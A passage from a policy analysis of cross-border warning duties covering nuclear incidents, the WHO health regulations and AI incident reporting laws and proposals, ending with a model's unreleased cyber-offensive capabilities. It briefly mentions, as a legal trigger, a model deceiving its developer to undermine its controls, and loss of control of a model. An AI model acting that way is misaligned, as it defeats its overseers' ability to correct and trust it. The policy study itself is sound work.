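Other countries then lost some of their means of checking. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. Its 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles include seven in Russia. Two of those seven stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*). Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that sending the data was voluntary. That claim had some legal basis, because the test-ban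 treaty had not entered into force.

The pattern of failures looked suspicious. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that the cloud drifted over European Russia and then towards Siberia, while two Russian stations far from its path kept working. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* cites an unnamed source in the nuclear industry who suggested that Russia wanted to hide which isotopes had escaped. Isotopes can reveal what kind of device exploded, so data on even a harmless release may give away a military secret. This does not prove that Russia switched the stations off deliberately, and at least two of the silent stations were sending data again by 20 August.

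Russia could not hide the explosion itself. Four CTBTO stations registered an event that coincided with it, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia's Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion*. But the stations best placed to sample the cloud were in Russia, and the next best were in Mongolia and northern China. In 2017, by contrast, the ruthenium passed over some thirty countries, each with its own detectors that Russia could not shut down. Foreign monitoring is therefore a much weaker substitute for notification when most of the evidence stays inside the source state.

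### The occupied plant at Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022, Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine. Secrecy has been less of a problem there than in the two earlier Russian cases, because Russia and Ukraine each want the world to blame the other for the danger. Both have told the IAEA about attacks on the plant, and their accounts often conflict.

The IAEA has therefore observed events itself as well as relaying information. It has kept its own staff at the plant since September 2022. According to the IAEA, users of its portal could read more than 90 posts about the situation in Ukraine in the year to June 2024, and the agency issued 67 public updates. It also lent eight radiation monitoring stations to neighbouring Moldova.

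The public updates cover dangers before any release. On 16 September 2025 the team heard shelling close to the plant and saw smoke from three places nearby. In early October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the plant had relied on emergency power for ten days and he was discussing with both governments how to reconnect it to the grid. Both statements appear in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

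The Early Notification Convention did not require most of this reporting, since its duty to notify begins only when an accident happens. It is unclear which government would have to notify other states if one did. The duty falls on the state with jurisdiction or control, and Ukraine has the legal claim to the plant while Russia controls it. The safest reading is that both would have to notify, because otherwise each could leave it to the other.

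The arrangement depends on Russia's consent. The IAEA's staff cannot go everywhere in the plant, and they rely on its Russian-controlled management for some information. Their presence still gives other countries faster warning than air filters could. The agency published the team's account of the shelling on the day it happened, whereas European laboratories raised the alarm about the ruthenium at least four days after its probable release.

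## Disease outbreaks and the International Health Regulations

Unlike reactor fallout, which harms the countries that the wind reaches, a new infectious disease can spread to any country with an airport. The International Health Regulations therefore require a government to report a dangerous outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, instead of working out which neighbours are at risk. Nearly every state has accepted the Regulations, and their trigger for reporting is more precise than the undefined one in the Early Notification Convention. But reporting an outbreak can be expensive for a state, because other countries may ban travellers from it within hours.

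### What SARS changed

Governments adopted the first version of the Regulations in 1951, and by 2002 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When people in Guangdong, in southern China, began falling ill with an unknown pneumonia that November, China had no duty under the Regulations to tell anyone.

WHO heard rumours of an outbreak and asked China about them. On 11 February 2003 the Chinese health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths from the disease later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked in to a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted, and the official count for the city soon rose from 37 to 339. SARS killed 774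 people before health authorities contained it in July.

WHO's member states had been discussing new rules since 1995. The SARS outbreak showed that the old rules worked badly for a new disease, because they relied on a list of known ones, and when officials wanted to hide information, because they relied on official reports. The member states adopted the revised Regulations in May 2005, which entered into force in June 2007. The revised Regulations cover any event that might threaten health in other countries, including chemical and radioactive contamination, and let WHO use information from any source. They bind every member state that does not reject them by a deadline, so WHO did not have to wait for each parliament to ratify them.

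### The four questions

When a government learns of a possible threat, it must assess it with a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The current version, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
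4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. An unusual illness that is likely to spread therefore qualifies before it has killed many people. States must report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza without applying the test. They must always apply it to cholera, Ebola and several other diseases.

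Officials still have to use their judgement, but non-binding guidance in the annex helps by dividing the four questions into eleven narrower ones. For example, it suggests that an unknown cause makes an event unusual and that cases among health workers indicate a serious impact.

Because of the fourth question, a government that expects other countries to close their borders has a stronger duty to report an outbreak, but that expectation also gives it a stronger motive not to.

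### Deadlines and unofficial reports

A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, not of the first case or the first report to reach the capital, so a slow assessment delays the duty. Another annex requires governments to have the capacity to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but it does not set a deadline for each outbreak. India, New Zealand and the United States later proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the notification article itself, as did Russia and Malaysia in slightly different words, according to a compilation of proposed amendments from WHO (2023). The text that governments adopted in 2024 does not include such a limit.

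WHO can ask the government concerned to verify an outbreak reported in the press, by doctors or online, without waiting for a notification. The government must reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours and supply whatever public health information it has. Other states must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller arriving from another country. The Early Notification Convention has no equivalent provisions.

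Unlike the IAEA, WHO generally cannot pass a state's notification on to other states until certain conditions hold. For example, it may do so once it has confirmed international spread, or if control measures are unlikely to work. Confidentiality makes early reporting less risky for the source state, but it delays the warning to other states.

WHO's director-general can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk and may need a coordinated response. The director-general must consult the source state and hear a committee of outside experts, but neither can block the decision. Declaring an emergency lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding. In November 2026 WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after such a committee met.

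### What China reported about COVID-19

The Regulations faced their hardest test in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about eleven million people. The main events were these:

- **27 December 2019:** A hospital reported several cases of pneumonia of unknown cause to a district disease control centre, according to a Chinese government white paper summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*.
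- **30 December:** The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and copies leaked online. WHO dates its first alerts to this day.
- **31 December:** The commission published a notice confirming 27 cases. WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website, and WHO staff also saw a media report on ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).
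- **1 January 2020:** WHO asked China to verify the reports.
- **3 January:** China gave WHO information on 44 cases.
- **5 January:** WHO told its member states and the public about the outbreak.
- **11–12 January:** A Chinese research team published the genome of the virus, and the national health authorities shared it with WHO the next day.
- **20–21 January:** A leading Chinese government adviser confirmed that the virus was passing between people, and WHO said the same a day later.
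- **30 January:** WHO declared an international emergency.

WHO thus learned of the outbreak from a public website and an unofficial network before the Chinese government told it anything directly. After SARS, governments had given WHO the power to use unofficial reports, and this saved at least three days.

The outbreak in China probably triggered the duty to notify by the end of December. Its cause was unknown, which made the event unusual. Foreign journalists were already asking about it, and under the guidance, such enquiries are a sign that travel or trade restrictions may follow. China could reply that the 24-hour period for notification had not begun because its officials had not finished their assessment.

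China's answer to WHO's 1 January request is harder to defend, because the Regulations required China to provide available information within 24 hours and it took about two days. The Regulations also required China to keep supplying detailed information, including laboratory results, but Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, more than a week before WHO received the genome. Other countries needed the genome to develop tests.

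### What the reviews concluded

Two groups of experts examined the response to COVID-19 for WHO's member states. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, co-chaired by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, looked at the whole international effort, and a separate review committee looked at how the Regulations had worked. Neither formally found that China had breached the Regulations.

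In its interim report, the Panel said that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully that January, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. In its final report, published in May 2021, the Panel said WHO should have taken a more precautionary approach and advised countries earlier that the virus could pass between people, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The Panel also thought the outbreak had probably qualified as an emergency by 22 January, when the expert committee first met. WHO declared an emergency eight days later, by which time the virus had reached 18 other countries.

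Those eight days may have mattered less than how governments responded to the declaration. A duty to warn does not oblige anyone to act on the warning, and many governments did little in February, even though the declaration was the highest alert WHO could issue.

The Panel put much of the blame on the rules, and recommended that WHO be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without a government's approval. The review committee put more weight on governments' failure to carry out the existing rules, especially those on preparedness. It also proposed an intermediate alert for events that need urgent attention but are not yet an international emergency. The two diagnoses are compatible, because China could have reported faster under the existing text, which also gave it room to delay.

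### What honesty cost South Africa

South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. The scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union's members agreed to similar restrictions on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. An American ban on most travellers from eight southern African countries began on 29 November.

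The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing viruses. The travel bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. In January 2022 WHO's expert committee advised governments to lift or ease their bans, noting that they had failed to limit Omicron's spread.

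Governments had reason to act quickly because nobody knew in the first days how severe Omicron was, and delaying its arrival even briefly could have given them time to vaccinate more people. But the United States did not extend its travel ban to European countries where the variant had also appeared, so the ban mainly affected the region whose scientists had first reported the variant.

The Regulations set limits on such measures. A state may adopt measures that go beyond WHO's recommendations only if it bases them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If the measures interfere significantly with travel or trade, the state must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot compel it to.

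Governments have often ignored these limits. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, an independent panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had adopted travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. By 23 March 2020, 174 countries, territories and areas had coronavirus travel restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether those border closures broke the Regulations or were a necessary precaution.

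### Whether bans deter reporting

Travel bans probably make governments less willing to report outbreaks, but there is little direct evidence. Officials who hide an outbreak seldom record why, and a late report may only mean that a country has few laboratories. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a plan for a study of reporting delays, distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. Bans can affect only willingness, at least in the short run.

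Some cases suggest that the prospect of trade and travel restrictions deters reporting. Ethiopia and Sudan have both reported "acute watery diarrhoea" during outbreaks that foreign doctors believed to be cholera, a disease that has led other countries to lose exports and tourists. South African scientists, however, announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022, only months after the Omicron travel bans. They worked in an open research system, though, and their government would have struggled to keep them quiet. Bans are more likely to influence a government that controls its laboratories and can expect to keep an outbreak secret for a few weeks.

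### The 2024 amendments

WHO's member states amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. They strengthen the duty to warn only modestly. The flow chart now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that fits the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. The original text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), says that a state "may" consult WHO about an event that it cannot yet assess fully, and the amended text says that it "should". Similarly, WHO "should", rather than "may", tell other countries about a danger when the affected state refuses its help and the danger is great enough to justify doing so.

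The amendments also define a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The review committee had instead proposed a lower level of alert that could be issued earlier. A state harmed by another's travel ban can now ask WHO's director-general to help arrange talks, but still cannot force the ban's removal. A new committee of the parties will oversee how states carry out the Regulations, but it will have no power to punish them.

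Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, and the United States and Italy were among those that did. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had until 19 March 2026 because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines.

### The position of the United States

The United States reversed its earlier policy when it rejected the amendments. The country and forty others had first proposed revising the Regulations, and the American health secretary, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the result in 2024, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* describes. After a change of president, the government sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to the federal health department's *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025).

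In a press release that day, HHS (2025) claimed that the amendments would let WHO "order global lockdowns". The amended regulations do not support this, because they define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice".

The United States has also tried to leave WHO altogether. It gave notice in January 2025 and announced a year later that its withdrawal was complete, having stopped its funding and withdrawn its staff, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the country pays its debts.

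*Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the United States has not legally left WHO. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The article treats payment as a condition of leaving, and the government has said it will not pay. In May 2026 the United States missed WHO's annual assembly for the first time, and WHO suspended the country's vote for the following year's meeting, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

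None of this clearly ends the United States' duty to report outbreaks. Rejecting the amendments leaves the 2005 text in place, and a state can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO. HHS itself warned that the amendments would bind the United States "regardless" of its withdrawal unless it rejected them, so it is hard to argue that the Regulations lapse with membership. Under the 2005 text, the United States must still maintain a point of contact and notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a qualifying event. Its willingness to do so is less certain. In October 2026 it joined Israel and Argentina in opposing a United Nations declaration on pandemics that 153 states supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

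## AI incident reporting laws and proposals for a multilateral duty

A government can warn others only about dangers it knows about. Health ministries learn of outbreaks from hospitals, and nuclear regulators learn of accidents from the plants they license. Until recently, AI developers had no similar duty to tell an authority when one of their systems caused serious harm or when thieves copied it.

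The European Union, California, New York and China now have rules that require companies to report some AI incidents to a public authority. Only the EU's rules require that authority to pass the information on outside its own country, and only within the EU. Apart from the channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026, no arrangement seems to require one government to tell another about an AI incident.

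### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, requires companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing or critical infrastructure ("providers of high-risk systems") to report any "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

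Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), an AI provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national office that enforces product safety rules) in the member state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. A guide from Standard Intelligence gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Freshfields, the authority then has seven days to act and must immediately notify the European Commission.

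The second duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign it promise to track, document and report incidents throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. The Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

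An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and made it unclear whether the first duty applies yet. It postponed most obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to be in force. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, and a company could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

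The duty for general-purpose models kept its original timetable, according to the National Law Review. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the omnibus, the AI Office also receives incident reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Frontier developers will therefore send many of their reports to a single office in Brussels.

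The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American developer may therefore have to report an incident to EU authorities even if the US government has not heard about it. The older treaties require the source state to warn the affected state, whereas under the Act the company warns the affected state's authorities without the source state's involvement.

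Article 78 of the Act also lets the Commission and the member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it, but nothing obliges them to.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Of the requirements in the four jurisdictions, this one comes closest to a warning before anything has gone wrong.

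SB 53 allows but does not require California to forward incident reports to the federal government, and it does not provide for telling foreign governments. The Japanese government, for example, would hear about an incident in San Francisco only if California chose to inform the federal government, which then chose to pass the information on.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act, which is due to apply from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state after they determine that it has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The two states have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a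 widening US-China divide*, a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override both state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House published a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would define the most powerful systems by the computing power used to train them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of a Geneva security institute, still described both state laws as current in July 2026.

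The US government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. This access could help officials learn about a dangerous capability, but the order does not require companies to report what happens after release.

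### China

China's shortest deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Most companies that run computer networks must report significant incidents to the provincial cyberspace administration within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and their sector's regulator. These rules would cover the theft of a model or an AI-driven attack on a power grid. They fit less well when a model gives someone useful advice on making a weapon, because no computer system has failed.

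China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. This places AI in the same system as floods and epidemics, in which officials report to their superiors. But the plan instructs only Chinese officials, so another government could not rely on it to demand a warning.

China added new AI rules while the EU was postponing some of its own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, lists Chinese measures issued in April and May 2026 on human-like chatbots and on AI agents.

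The same report assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. That second figure probably overstates how many countries have arrangements for notification, because it also covers easier forms of cooperation. More than half of the countries did well on taking part in international bodies and standards work, so they appear more willing to do that than to exchange warnings.

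### Triggers that wait for harm

A warning is most useful before harm occurs, but most of these laws require a report only afterwards. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed a flow chart of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and ran ten cases through it. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk and made the judgements themselves, so the results show where the criteria are weak but not how often they would fail.

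One of the escalated cases was an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The company could see the attackers at work on its own system, but developers often see the dangerous event and never learn what follows. For instance, if thieves copy a model's weights, they can run the model on their own computers, and the developer may never find out whether they used it to hurt anyone.

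Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as treating the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only kind of incident that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls. All four parts of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also require something to have gone wrong already, although the EU's code of practice partly fixes this with its five-day rule on stolen weights.

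The researchers would require immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed, when a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of its model. They took the idea from the International Health Regulations, which require states to report a single case of smallpox without further analysis. This approach would suit a duty between states, since a government could not delay by saying it was still measuring the damage.

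Other harms build up from events that are each too small to report. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Any one image might fall below the threshold for international action, but the total exceeded it. EU rules already require banks and insurers to add up computer failures that share a cause, and Gomez and colleagues want the same for AI.

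Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Alerts issued every week would soon be useless, so the researchers suggest reporting only abnormal rises above an agreed baseline. No such baseline exists yet, and AI companies hold most of the data needed to set one.

### The Council of Europe's convention

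The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven other states signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. According to LexBlog, it enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened.

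The convention requires governments to ensure that the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a newsletter article, summarises this as a duty to assess systems before making them widely available. The duty might cover a model that could help someone build a weapon, since the right to life is a human right, but the negotiators did not write the treaty with such dangers in mind.

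Article 25 comes closest to a duty to notify. The parties "shall, as appropriate" exchange relevant and useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. This obligation is broader than anything in the domestic laws, and it binds states directly. But it has no trigger, deadline or point of contact, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide what to share and when. A party could comply by sending an occasional report on its policies, and it would be hard to show that it had broken Article 25 by staying silent about a particular incident.

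The treaty excludes much of what other states would most want to hear about. It does not cover national defence, and it exempts activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most capable model may be in use only for research and testing for months before its release. More ratifications would not remove these gaps.

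### What the multilateral proposals specify

Several groups have proposed that governments tell each other more about dangerous AI. Most of the proposals name the institutions that should exchange information, but leave for later what would trigger an exchange and how soon it would have to happen.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Their March 2024 meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked governments to register powerful models and training runs at home, but did not ask them to tell anyone abroad. That September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) went further and called on each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would together draw up a global contingency plan and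 commit to "model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans". The statement did not define an incident or say how quickly one authority should tell another.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has made a far more specific proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. A state would have to report any run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations to a new international agency before it began, and hand over the training code. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. A state that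 discovered a run above the limit would have to report it and stop it.

This is prior notification with a veto, a power that neither the Espoo Convention nor the *Lac Lanoux* tribunal gave affected states. It also does little to inform those states, because the agency would share what it learned about a declared run only if it found a violation.

A later version from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps both thresholds but puts the United States and China in charge at first. Its ban would have covered models that were already public, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted amount of training. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement.

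Governments that reject the ban could still use its computing threshold to trigger a duty to notify other states. Developers can estimate how much computing a training run will need before it starts, so officials would not have to predict whether the model will be dangerous. But better methods keep making models more capable for the same amount of computing, so the threshold would need regular revision.

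The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has concentrated on the format of incident reports. Its common reporting framework of February 2025 has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. The European Commission (2025) sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with the OECD's work "wherever possible". A shared format would let governments read each other's reports quickly, but the framework does not oblige any government to send them.

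The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses the monitor's data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor draws on news reports, so growing press interest in AI could explain part of the increase. It also misses incidents that companies have kept quiet.

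The United Nations invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The UN's new scientific panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That is a strong argument for early warning, but the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027.

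According to Tanner and colleagues, experts at a private discussion later that month doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Two other 2026 proposals deal more directly with warnings. The World Internet Conference suggests cross-border contact points, criteria for escalating an incident, response deadlines and joint exercises, but doesn't specify how long the deadlines should be. GCSP's article proposes that companies everywhere report critical incidents within about 72 hours, and says this would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The comparison is wrong for nuclear power, where the Early Notification Convention requires notice "forthwith", and for public health, where the International Health Regulations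 allow 24 hours after a government has assessed an outbreak.

No published multilateral proposal seems to take the Espoo Convention as its model. The literature does cite the Early Notification Convention, but only as one precedent among several. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report cites it in a footnote, as part of a general argument that AI governance can learn about emergency response from nuclear safety. Gomez and colleagues list it beside rules on health, finance and cybersecurity, and borrow more from the health regulations. This may be partly because neither treaty transfers easily to AI. Espoo relies on projects needing government approval, which most governments do not require for a new AI model. The nuclear convention relies on a physical release that instruments can measure.

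### Whether governments can report what they do not know

Even governments that signed a notification treaty in good faith could not report AI incidents they did not know about. Gomez and colleagues found that, for most types of AI incident, almost all the early evidence is inside the companies, which have the least reason to report it.

The companies already share some of this information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its work in the slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by NIST. Its members exchange details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments. It also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That concern is fair for a full report but less so for a first alert, and the nuclear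 convention addresses it by requiring a brief notice at once and the details later.

The most direct answer is to make companies report to their own governments first, as the IDAIS scientists proposed. An international duty could also lead governments to require these reports. The International Health Regulations require states to be able to detect outbreaks as well as report them, and under the no-harm rule governments are already expected to look for hazardous activities under their control. On that view, a government that never asked companies about a hazard would have a poor excuse for not knowing about it. But countries with few AI specialists would struggle to judge what a developer told them.

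Others also sometimes learn of AI incidents before the companies do. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence operations that used AI, and that data from AI companies would not have revealed the pattern. A treaty could therefore have affected states report what they find too, as the health regulations do, though the nuclear convention does not.

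The EU's approach partly avoids the problem, because foreign companies must report incidents to the EU even if their own governments don't require them to report anything. But it depends on a company wanting to sell in the EU, so a model used only inside an American or Chinese laboratory may not be covered.

Open-weight models are even harder to cover with incident reporting laws. Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see how they use it, so a law requiring the developer to report incidents will produce very few reports. Governments would have to learn about misuse from its victims or from their own investigators.

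## Claude Mythos and advance warning of a dangerous capability

Most laws on AI incidents apply only after something has gone wrong. In the spring of 2026 there was a chance to warn other countries earlier, because Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, discovered that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software that almost every country uses. No treaty required anyone to notify other states. Anthropic briefed American officials before it announced the model on 7 April, and a British government institute tested it, but most other governments seem to have learned of it from the announcement.

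### What the model could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos widely on 24 February, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model. Over the next six weeks they tried it on real software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote programs to exploit them. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

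The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without training aimed specifically at it, so Anthropic could measure it only once the model existed. By contrast, a government knows that it is planning a reactor, or another project on the Espoo Convention's list, long before anyone builds it.

Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he shared the wider worry. The founder of a security firm showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But detecting one flaw is a narrower task than searching whole programs and building attacks without help.

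The best independent evidence comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so.

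The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

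### Who knew before 7 April

Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many of the partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when the project was announced, so some private companies knew about the danger before most governments did.

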